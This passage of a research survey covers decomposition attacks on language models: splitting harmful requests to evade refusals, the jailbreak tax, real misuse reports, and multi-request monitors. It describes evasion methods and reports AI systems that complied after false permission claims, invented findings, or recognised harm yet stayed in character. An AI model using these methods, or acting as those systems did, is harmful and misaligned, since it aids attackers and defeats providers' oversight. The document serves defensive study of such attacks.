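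Size is a poor predictor of how well models from different families perform as attackers. Mistral 7B did better than both Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, a larger model from the same company as Mistral 7B. But in the automated hacking test, where the attacker model had to propose practice tasks and learn from Opus's solutions, Mixtral succeeded on 22% of the tasks and Mistral 7B on only 5%. Neither model refused more than 1% of the time, so refusals don't explain the reversal.

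One possible explanation is that Mistral was better at altering a finished program, while Mixtral was better at choosing useful examples and applying them to a new problem. The tasks also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this, but it does show that attacker models may rank differently in different kinds of attack.

### Better open models

A more capable attacker model can make better use of help, but it also needs less of it. Brown and colleagues' biology test shows both effects, and the table gives the results with GPT-5 as the target.

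| Attacker model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28–33% | 45% | 12–18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 |

With six subquestions and no special training, the four larger models reached 71–78%, compared with 45% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of Qwen2.5-72B's advantage over the 7B model came from its own knowledge, since GPT-5's help added only about 10 points to its score. Relative to the questions each model missed alone, GPT-5 helped the larger model about as much as the smaller one, or slightly more. Its help closed roughly 31% of the larger model's gap to a perfect score and 18–24% of the smaller model's.

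The large uplifts for Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B are misleading. Brown and colleagues note that refusals lowered both models' scores when they worked alone. An attacker would remove those refusals first, which would raise the baseline and shrink the uplift. Some of the apparent help from GPT-5 may be information the attacker model already had but refused to give when asked directly.

On the ten hard hacking tasks in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' experiment, the difference between open models was even larger. Gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and up to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. GLM-5, another open-weight model, solved 90% alone and 90–100% with help, so an attacker who could run it would have gained at most one task from GPT-5.2. The gain for gpt-oss-120b may be an overestimate, because it had a simpler set-up when it worked alone than when it directed the other agents.

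Russinovich and colleagues suggest that larger attacker models could plan better, keep track of more and gain more uplift than the 31B model they tested. This is plausible for tasks that remain too hard for open models, but on tasks that open models have learned to do, uplift falls towards zero even as the attacker achieves more. Measurements of uplift therefore go out of date when a better open model appears. A provider that tests only with a 7B attacker model may also greatly overestimate what its own model adds.

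Even if open models caught up completely, a commercial service might still help an attacker because, as Brown and colleagues point out, it could run much faster than the attacker's own hardware or have access to better tools. Two models of similar overall ability can also have different strengths. In Jones and colleagues' hacking test, Mixtral and Claude 3 Haiku each solved at most 10.8% of the 130 tasks alone, but Mixtral solved 17.7% when it had Haiku's solutions to study. That is 23 tasks instead of 14, a gain that could be due to chance.

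An attacker model's refusals can stop an attack, as Llama 2 13B's 84% refusal rate shows. For this reason, Russinovich and colleagues want developers to make refusals harder to remove from open models. To test these protections, they propose checking whether a modified model still refuses and whether it can still plan a long task and use outside help. A model that answers every request but can no longer keep track of a task would be a poor attacker, though a person could still split the request by hand.

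## Measurements of how good the reassembled answers are

An attacker can get an answer to every subquestion and still end up with a poor result. Suppose someone wants to build a footbridge and writes to three engineers without mentioning the bridge. She asks one how much weight to allow for a crowd, another what size beam will span 12 metres, and a third how much weight clay soil can bear. The plan she builds from their replies can go wrong in several ways.

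She may have missed a question. If she never asks how high the stream rises in a flood, her bridge could wash away even if all three answers she got are correct.

An answer may be too general because the engineer who gave it didn't know what it was for. Clay can be soft or very stiff, so the soil engineer gives her a range whose highest figure is several times the lowest. An engineer who knew about the bridge would have told her to test the soil on the bank.

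Answers that are each correct may not fit together, because they can rest on different assumptions. For example, one engineer says to allow 5 kilonewtons per square metre for a crowd. The engineer who designs the beam assumes that it will hold up the floor of a house, where 1.5 is a normal allowance. The beam is therefore designed for less than a third of the crowd's load.

An answer may also be wrong. If the beam engineer misplaces a decimal point, the person who asked probably won't know enough about beams to notice.

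An attacker model has the same problems. Working in rounds helps with missing questions and mismatched answers, because the model can review its answers and ask again. Vague answers are harder to fix, since the context that would sharpen them may also make the target model refuse. The attacker model can check code for errors by running it, as Gemma did in the hacking tests, but it can't run a laboratory procedure.

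### Splitting questions that the model would answer anyway

To measure how much accuracy is lost by splitting a question, researchers can use questions that the target model doesn't refuse. The model then answers both the whole question and its parts, so refusals can't distort the comparison. Brown and colleagues did this with the WMDP questions, on which decomposition scored lower than asking directly. On their own harder questions, which GPT-4.1 refused, decomposition did better because asking directly got no answer. Since splitting a question lowers accuracy, it's worth doing only when the model refuses the whole question.

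Their other results give a rough idea of how large the loss is. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 88.7% of the hard biology questions correctly under the best jailbreak, so it can answer at least that many. Decomposition against Gemini with Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model scored 79.3%, a loss of at least nine points, or about 11% of Gemini's jailbroken score.

The score was 88% with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the attacker model, so most of the loss probably came from the small model's part of the work. But the larger model scored 68% alone, so it may have filled gaps from its own knowledge. Nine points is also fewer than five questions out of 50.

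The results for Llama 3.1 8B on easier questions support the same conclusion. Even when a jailbreak got every subquestion answered, the attack did worse than putting the whole questions to a copy of Llama with its refusals removed. The answers to the subquestions therefore didn't recover everything the model knew, although the jailbreak may have made some of them worse.

These multiple-choice tests probably understate the loss on open-ended work, because a missing fact does no harm if it wouldn't have changed the choice.

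### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks also reduce answer quality, so an attacker choosing between a jailbreak and decomposition has to compare the two losses. Both are hard to measure because few people can tell whether a harmful answer is correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. The researchers told some models not to discuss mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse those subjects. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school arithmetic to mention things like bombs, which set off the model's own refusals. They also made a version about things like unicorns and kept only the questions the model got right in it, so that odd wording alone couldn't explain a wrong answer.

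They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the model's accuracy under each with its normal accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school mathematics problems. Under PAIR, a jailbreak that keeps rewriting a prompt, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving it able to solve about 8% of the problems. A jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples of answered questions barely reduced accuracy.

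A jailbreak's success rate at avoiding refusals was a poor guide to the quality of the answers. PAIR and a related method got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the reworded arithmetic questions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

Of the eight jailbreaks, the rewriting ones are the most like decomposition, because another model rewords the request and can lose a number or a condition. But in a decomposition attack, the attacker model still has the original question when it combines the answers, so it may be able to detect what is missing. The researchers didn't test decomposition, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how much decomposition degrades answers.

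The jailbreak tax was about as high on the 405B version of Llama 3.1 as on the 8B version. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the 2026 follow-up on Claude models, found instead that the tax shrank as models became more capable. The two studies used mostly different jailbreaks. In the follow-up, 19 of the 28 disguised the text with a cipher or encoding, and stronger models are better at decoding. The follow-up's researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result.

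The table gives accuracy with no jailbreak and the average under all 28, with Opus 4.6 at its longest reasoning setting.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
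| Long laboratory planning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Opus 4.6 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on the planning questions, which accounts for most of its overall loss. Its average loss on the other four tests was only 3.5%. The planning questions are long, so the typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, roughly ten times as many as on the other tests.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals worked as an agent on open-ended biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with losses ranging from under 2% to 76%. When a jailbreak used a cipher, the agent was supposed to keep its work in that cipher, but on average it did so in only 28–77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. The 40% average may therefore be a poor estimate of how much performance a well-prepared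 attacker would lose.

Subquestions are in plain language, so a decomposition attack doesn't lose answer quality to decoding. But it has other losses that a better target model can't fix, such as when the attacker model leaves out a necessary question. As target models improve, a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards should lose less answer quality, while decomposition will still depend on the attacker model to choose the questions and combine the answers.

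### Biology plans graded against a marking scheme

In their biology test, Russinovich and colleagues graded long written answers, which are closer to what an attacker would want than multiple-choice answers. A specialist in biological risk wrote scenarios covering eight steps of a hypothetical attack, with a 100-point marking scheme for each. The researchers used five prompts per step and ran each five times, so each average in the table covers 200 answers. The "harness" is the software that supports the attacker model.

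| Set-up | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 62.3 | 13.2 |
| Gemma with the harness | 75.3 | 12.7 |
| Gemma with the harness and GPT-5.5 | 83.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemma with the harness and Grok-4.3 | 83.1 | 9.7 |

Of the 20.8-point rise from 62.3 to 83.1, 13.0 points came from the harness, without any help from the target, although the paper's abstract credits the whole rise to consulting a stronger model. GPT-5.5 added the other 7.8 points, a little over a third of the total. Random variation between runs is too small to explain that gain, though the result rests on only 40 prompts.

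Individual results also varied widely around the average. On one step, the target models added almost nothing, and on another Grok-4.3 added about 15 points. The scores were less spread out when Gemma had help, which suggests that the help raised weak answers more than good ones. High scores also have less room to rise, which would narrow the spread too.

The harness gave Gemma context from the marking scheme, along with instructions for splitting the task. Some of the 13.0 points may therefore come from information about what the judge would reward, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Gemma had the same context when it consulted GPT-5.5, so the context can't directly explain the further 7.8 points. It may have helped Gemma choose good questions, in which case a real attacker would gain less from the target. But it may also have raised the baseline, leaving the target less to add.

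Grok-4.3 marked the answers and was also one of the two target models. If it had favoured text based on its own replies, Gemma should have scored higher with Grok's replies than with GPT-5.5's, but the averages were the same. This doesn't rule out a preference for the style of strong models in general. Grok would also tend to miss mistakes that it would make itself. The specialist reviewed the final answers, but Grok assigned the scores.

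A plan can score highly and still fail in a laboratory. A bridge plan that discusses load, span, soil and flooding could earn most of the marks even if its beam is too thin. Russinovich and colleagues also warn against reading the scores as evidence of practical success.

### Whether a stronger target gives better material

In August 2026, *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* tested how much the choice of target model matters. It used 600 harmful requests, 50 in each of 12 subject areas. The attacker model, the modified Qwen2.5-14B, reworded its subquestions to sound neutral, and each target answered them in one to three sentences. The four judges compared targets in pairs, and a target won if at least three judges preferred its combined answers.

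Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models tended to give better results than smaller ones. GPT-5.2 also did well. DeepSeek-Chat did worse than its general ability would suggest, probably because it refused more subquestions outright than any other target.

The judges also scored each result separately, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific answer. The table gives the average scores and how often each target refused a subquestion.

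| Target model | Refused outright | Partly refused | Score of combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

The larger models in each family refused more often than the smallest one but produced better material. GPT-5.2 partly refused almost a fifth of the subquestions but had the highest score. In a partial refusal, a model declines the harmful purpose but gives some relevant information, which the attacker model can use.

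The scores are hard to believe. Qwen3-0.6B is a tiny model and is unlikely to know enough about a dozen specialist subjects to earn 0.845. The judges may have been too generous, since each gave full marks to between 69% and 90% of the results. The attacker model may also have supplied much of the content. It was told to use only the target's answers, but it was more than twenty times the size of Qwen3-0.6B and could see the original request. Running it without the target's answers would show how much it contributed. Neither the scores nor the comparisons measure what an attacker gains over asking a model directly.

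The comparisons between targets are more informative, but the judges often disagreed. For Qwen3-32B against GPT-5.2, at least three of the four judges agreed on a winner in 81% of cases, and all four agreed in 20.5%. If the judges had tossed coins, those figures would have been 62.5% and 12.5%. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, this pair scored only 0.07. The other pairs scored from 0.15 to about 0.43. It is reasonably secure that larger models do better than much smaller ones, but the judges can't reliably rank two strong targets.

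The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect better material from larger models. Let $R$ be the probability that the combined answers form a forbidden result, and $R^*$ the same probability if the target reproduced the patterns in its training data perfectly. For $k$ subquestions,

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}$$

where $\Delta$ measures, in nats per answer, how far the target is from that perfect imitation. Larger models usually have a smaller $\Delta$. If the training data contains the pieces of a dangerous plan, a larger model's risk must therefore lie within a narrower range around $R^*$.

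In practice, the limit is very loose. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with five subquestions the theorem rules nothing out unless $\Delta$ is below 0.4 nats for a whole answer. For an 80-token answer, that is 0.005 nats per token, a very close match. The theorem also doesn't show that risk rises with model size, because a smaller model's risk could be above or below $R^*$. The evidence that stronger targets help more has to come from the experiments.

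### What trials with people would add

In all these experiments, the attacker is a model and the result is text. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak model without safeguards can serve as an imperfect proxy for a person without expertise. A person may do worse than the model because they lose track of a long plan or fail to physically carry out a correct instruction. They may also do better because they can see that something has gone wrong and ask about it. Only a trial with people can show which effect is larger.

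*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind. The trial tested practical success, which the rubric scores can't measure. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five laboratory tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received only the goal of each task, with no protocol, so they had to work out what to ask.

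*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices on computer-based work. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a technical background and programming experience did longer coding and agent tasks. A study like this can show whether a model helps people get better answers, but not whether they can use those answers in a laboratory.

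Neither design isolates the effect of splitting requests. In the laboratory trial, the models' safety classifiers were switched off, so participants had less reason to hide their purpose. A trial of decomposition would need at least two more groups, one using models with their normal safeguards and another using the same models through software that splits requests and combines the answers. The difference between those two groups' results would show how much decomposition helps a real person.

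Such a trial would have to be large. With 153 people divided evenly between two groups, the margin of error on a difference in success rates can reach 16 percentage points. Halving that margin would take about 300 people in each group.

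## Split requests observed in real misuse

Real offenders also split up their work, some to avoid a refusal and others just to organise a large job. Many also lie to the model about who they are, so it is hard to tell whether the lie or the splitting got them the answer. The evidence comes mainly from security researchers who have found offenders' chat logs and from AI companies that investigate their own users.

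### Logs that offenders left exposed

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of offenders' prompt logs. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the computers they run on. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the researchers found the logs after hackers accidentally exposed them online.

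The researchers saw offenders split risky work across several sessions and files, and judged this an effective way around safeguards. They don't report how many offenders did it. They say that most of the time an offender claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some offenders described their work as a hacking competition or a paid search for bugs. Others wrote a standing permission into the assistant's memory so they didn't have to repeat the claim in each session.

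Many offenders apparently did not need to split their requests. One Chinese-speaking operator got an assistant to carry out more than 4,200 actions in just two very long sessions. The operator repeatedly called the work a competition, though the targets seemed to be live services. Another offender was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model could see most of the scheme and at first called it "phishing-adjacent", but stopped objecting when the offender claimed that the recipients were former users of his own site.

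The study's clearest case of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that broke into organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, without supervision. Its operators divided each campaign in advance among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles and 15 written playbooks, so no agent was given the whole objective. The researchers call this the toolkit's core evasion technique, but it also let the campaigns run unattended, so the operators would have needed some division of labour even if no model refused.

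The researchers found almost no sign of refusals in the Hephaestus material. They don't mention the operators falsely claiming permission, but the operators also worded their instructions neutrally, so splitting may not be the only reason the models complied. The models might even have accepted the whole request unsplit, since other offenders got similar help just by claiming to own the target.

### Whether existing skill sets the limit

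Cisco Talos concludes that an offender's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. One novice got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs to use with it. The model began to object only after it had supplied the basic tool. By then the novice depended on the model to repair the tool, and had to keep arguing with it to get help.

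The bulk emailer was also a weak programmer, but he knew the email business well. He could tell when the model's delivery statistics were implausible and made it look for the fault. Knowing the business seems to have helped him more than programming skill would have. Similarly, the best attacker models in the laboratory were the ones that could test an answer and build on it.

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases from the previous nine months. It says sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In one case, a lone French-speaking activist ran Claude on stolen access keys to break into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk offenders better than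 technical skill does.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. An offender may be skilled at organising a team of AI agents without being a good programmer. The samples also differ, since Cisco Talos studied people careless enough to expose their logs, while the September report covers the most notable cases that Anthropic found. Neither group measured what the same person could do with and without a model, so neither can say how far AI makes up for a lack of skill.

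### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says it confirmed a handful of break-ins. The company estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

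The group had built a framework in which Claude divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the framework combined the results across sessions. This closely resembles the laboratory attacks, except that the model that did the splitting still had its safeguards.

The attackers therefore had to get at least one copy of Claude, the one dividing up the attack, to accept a fairly large part of the job. They posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests, and Anthropic calls this role-play the key to persuading Claude.

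The false story and the splitting were both used throughout, so the case can't show how well either would have worked alone. The report describes no test of this, but Anthropic could run one by replaying the requests to the same model, both whole and split, each with and without the story. If the split requests worked equally well without the story, that would be strong evidence that splitting was enough.

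Besides avoiding refusals, splitting the work helped the framework attack several targets at once and make several requests per second at its peak, which would have been difficult in a single conversation.

The campaign's results also had the quality problems that researchers find in reassembled answers. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check everything it claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

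### Building blocks and job applications

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a simpler case, in which ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests for malicious code. The developer then asked for "building-block code", pieces that also had innocent uses, and "likely assembled" them elsewhere. A person apparently did the splitting, and the report mentions no false claim of authorisation.

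The word "likely" matters because OpenAI could not verify what happened outside ChatGPT. It also found no evidence that the developer gained any ability beyond what public sources could have provided. The case is therefore good evidence that someone responded to refusals by asking for smaller pieces, but much weaker evidence that the pieces made a difference.

The full report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), also describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each stuck to one kind of technical work. Keeping the tasks apart could have hidden their common purpose, but the accounts may also have belonged to several people with different jobs. OpenAI doesn't say which explanation is right.

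The case in OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) is a much poorer match for a decomposition attack. Accounts used OpenAI's models to prepare applications for remote technology jobs, possibly under false pretences. According to the table reproduced in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Report Identifies Malicious Use of AI in Cloud-Based Cyber Threats* (2025), scripts ran in a loop to produce consistent work histories, qualifications and references.

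A loop like this repeats a task instead of splitting it. Honest applicants ask for help with CVs every day, so there was little reason to expect a refusal. The scripts made bulk applications quicker to produce. The applicants may have lied to employers, but that is different from telling the model a false story to get past its safeguards.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several cases of divided work or of requests that look harmless on their own. The table shows who divided the work and the apparent reason.

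| Operation | Who divided the work | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian surveillance tools | A person | To avoid refusals |
| Weapons development in Yemen | A small team | To hide the purpose and organise the work |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | A lead AI agent | To organise the work |
| Russian purchasing network | No deliberate split described | The job already consisted of separate errands |
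| Deceptive dating apps | The app developers | To give different models different jobs |

The Iranian case comes closest to a laboratory comparison. The offender wanted tools for spying on people in Iran, and Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the offender broke the work into ordinary-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic doesn't mention a false claim of authorisation, so a cover story is less likely to explain the difference here than in the espionage campaign.

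Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown. The smaller tasks also sounded more innocent, which might have mattered more than their size. If "nine out of ten" refers to exactly ten requests, the true refusal rate for direct requests could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

The team in Yemen was writing guidance software for rockets and missiles. It spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose, and concealed which products the software was for. It also gave several copies of Claude separate roles, such as writing code and reviewing it. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The team later test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

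The espionage group's lead agent divided up reconnaissance and other work so that many agents could do it in parallel. Anthropic presents this as a way of working faster and doesn't say it was meant to prevent refusals. But the same design can keep each agent from learning what the work is for, as secret programmes have done with people. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

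In the Russian purchasing case, someone at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says the price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane. But buying goods normally involves separate tasks like these, so the separation alone doesn't show a decomposition attack. The buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan to evade European trade controls. Someone splitting up the work to hide its purpose would be unlikely to state that purpose in a request.

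The dating apps divided the work among models from several companies. Claude wrote messages for fake profiles, a smaller model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third model made pictures. Anthropic says the instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and that the money-making scheme and the deception weren't visible in any single exchange. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Computer agents in laboratory tests have also sometimes recognised a problem without refusing.

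### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police later said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. Brown and colleagues cite the case as a real example of decomposition, but the evidence for that is weak.

The reported queries were ordinary look-ups, and there is no report of a script or second model splitting a request. Anyone planning a complicated project asks several questions, and someone with a harmful plan may ask questions that look innocent without trying to disguise them. There would be stronger evidence of a decomposition attack if the user had asked for help with the whole plan, been refused, and then broken it into parts, or if he had discussed in messages how to hide his purpose.

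The case is better described as research with a chatbot, and it provides no evidence about automated decomposition attacks. A broad definition could still include it, because he may have combined the answers himself, but that definition would also cover an offender who looked up several facts in a library.

### Why there is no reliable rate

The Iranian and Russian-speaking cases are good evidence that some offenders turn to smaller requests when a model refuses the direct ones. It's much harder to say how common this is, because investigators study only the offenders they find.

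Offenders who split their work from the start may be especially hard to find. Suppose 100 offenders ask for what they want directly and another 100 split every request. Refusals draw attention to the first group, so investigators catch 50 of them but only five of the second group. Splitting would then appear in about 9% of known cases, although half of the offenders did it.

The published cases could also make splitting look more common than it is. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. An elaborate system of AI agents is more likely to be chosen than someone who asks for code and gets it.

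Failed attempts are hard to count too. An offender may get useless answers and give up, or get every piece and be unable to combine them. Neither is likely to lead to a victim or an investigation, so the known cases can't show what share of attempts succeed, even if investigators describe each one accurately.

Every investigator also sees only part of the activity. AI companies can examine activity across their own services, but not what offenders do with another company's model or on their own computers. One group of biology researchers reached Claude through a service that kept no record of their conversations, so even Anthropic couldn't see what they said. Cisco Talos had logs from several companies' assistants, but only those that offenders had left behind. In one case it had no conversations, only the instructions the offender had written for the assistant and the resulting files.

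### What offenders would have done without the model

Anthropic also tries to measure uplift by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Unlike laboratory researchers, it can't run the attacker again without the model, so it has to estimate what the attacker would have managed alone. Its claim that a campaign would once have needed a whole team may well be right, but it has no comparison group to confirm this.

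OpenAI's finding that the malware developer gained no new abilities doesn't show that the model's help was harmless. Information can be public and still take weeks to find, understand and turn into working code. A model that saves an offender those weeks may enable an attack they would otherwise have abandoned.

Some offenders got around refusals by using a more permissive model. Cisco Talos followed one who argued at length with a guarded model about attacking apps on Telegram, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The platform used by the biology researchers automatically sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.

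Even if these offenders had split their requests and got answers from the guarded model, it might have helped them little, because they had another model that would do the work.

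## Tests of monitors that look at several requests together

The natural defense against split requests is a monitor that stores earlier requests and judges each new one alongside them. In the party example, the assistant could keep a list of what each person has asked and become suspicious when the same person asks about the caterer's bill, the hall and the cousins' flight.

The information censorship described earlier would limit what every user can learn. A monitor is meant to leave most users alone and find the few who combine answers for a harmful purpose, so it has to group the right requests. It will miss the connection between parts of an attack if it groups too few requests, and if it groups requests from unrelated people, their harmless questions can look like one person's attack.

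### Reading a conversation as it grows

The simplest monitor rereads the conversation after each new message and estimates whether the tasks so far serve a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed this design in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), which also introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,641 harmful and harmless tasks split into ordinary-looking steps.

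*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) tested this design and several variants on 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm. The open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote an agent's replies and simulated the results of its actions. The table gives the results when Gemma 4 was also the monitor. Each monitor was allowed to flag up to 10% of the harmless conversations. A flag counts as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal.

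| What the monitor does | AUC | Attacks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Uses one of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues' prompts | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |
| Reads everything so far, judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything so far, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Picks out relevant quotes, then judges them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

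With all nine models tested both ways, the monitor flagged more attacks when it had a memory of earlier requests. The share flagged rose from 90% to 97% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 35% to 95% with Mistral Small 3.2. But with Gemma, the monitor flagged 78% even without memory, so many of these tasks had at least one step that looked suspicious by itself. Memory might help more against a better-disguised attack, or such an attack might leave fewer signs to detect.

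The timing scores make the monitors' timing look worse than it was. Late flags matter most, because stolen data can't be taken back, but they occurred in at most 3% of attacks. Most badly timed flags came early. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a forged document, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. A provider would probably welcome most of them. However, the researchers chose the timing thresholds on the test data itself, and using separate data instead lowered Gemma's timing scores by about 12 points on average.

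Pramod and colleagues also made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the tasks together still flagged 82–99% of these on nine models. They count these flags as false alarms because the agent did no harm. A provider looking for attackers might disagree, since the user had still asked for something harmful.

Nearly half of the benchmark's roughly 6,200 conversations test prompt injection, where the harmful instruction arrives in something the agent reads. The monitor that judged the tasks together did little better than chance on these, with an AUC of 0.52. Judging the agent's actions raised the AUC to 0.985 and lowered it by only 0.008 on split tasks, so a provider that wants one monitor for both problems should have it judge the agent's actions.

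Rereading is the main source of extra computation. If a monitor rereads the whole conversation after each message, it reads 2,485 messages in total over a 70-message conversation, about 35 times as many as if it read each one once. Reusing earlier computation would reduce this. The larger weakness is that the monitoring works only if the whole attack happens in one conversation, and the guest of honour used three conversations.

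### When attackers are rare

Attacks may make up half of the conversations in a test but almost none of those in a real service. Suppose a service has a million users and one in 10,000 is an attacker. A monitor that detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 90 attackers and 9,999 honest users, so about one in 112 flagged users is an attacker.

| False-alarm rate | Attackers flagged | Honest users flagged | Attackers among flagged users |
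|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Catching more attackers hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 100 attackers but still wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, only one in 101 flagged users would be an attacker. Stefan Axelsson described the same problem in 2000 for systems that detect computer break-ins.

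A second monitor can help a great deal if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 attackers and about 100 honest users among the 10,089 users that the first monitor flagged. But if the first monitor wrongly flags a virologist's questions, the second probably will too.

The 10% false-alarm rate in Pramod and colleagues' main results is therefore far too high to block users automatically. Most of their main monitors could rarely be set to keep false alarms to 2%.

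### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

Brown and colleagues tied their monitor's memory to the user's account to catch an attacker who starts a new conversation for each subquestion. The monitor scores every request with the version of Llama Guard 3 they had trained on the attacks, and keeps the user's 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. When a new request arrives, a model reads the list and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the service refuses the user's later requests.

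The researchers tested this on simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when Llama-3-70B read the list, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard read it. The larger model seems to be better at finding a pattern across requests.

These gains may not come entirely from memory. The 0.76 matches the trained Llama Guard's score on single subquestions, while the 0.79 is a score on whole users, and a user with many requests gives a classifier more evidence.

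Precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers, fell for every classifier when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's traffic. The scores used to choose requests for the list help explain this. If four of a user's 400 requests are harmful and the AUC is 0.76, about 24% of the safe requests, or 95, outrank the average harmful one, but the list has only 30 places. Requests on unrelated subjects would seldom make the list, though, so the problem would be worst for someone who asks many legitimate questions about the same subject.

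The monitor adds fairly little overhead, since it stores at most 30 requests per user and makes one extra model call for each new request. The provider also needs to know which requests come from the same person.

### Finding requests with a common purpose

A provider can instead look for related requests across all its accounts. An ordinary search finds text with similar wording or subject matter, so it wouldn't connect a caterer's bill to a cousin's flight. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* therefore trained a small model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to treat subquestions from the same task as similar. For each new request, it retrieves up to five earlier ones, and a general-purpose model decides whether the group suggests a harmful task. IntentAlign-MiniLM has 22 million parameters, less than a hundredth of the size of the models used for that decision.

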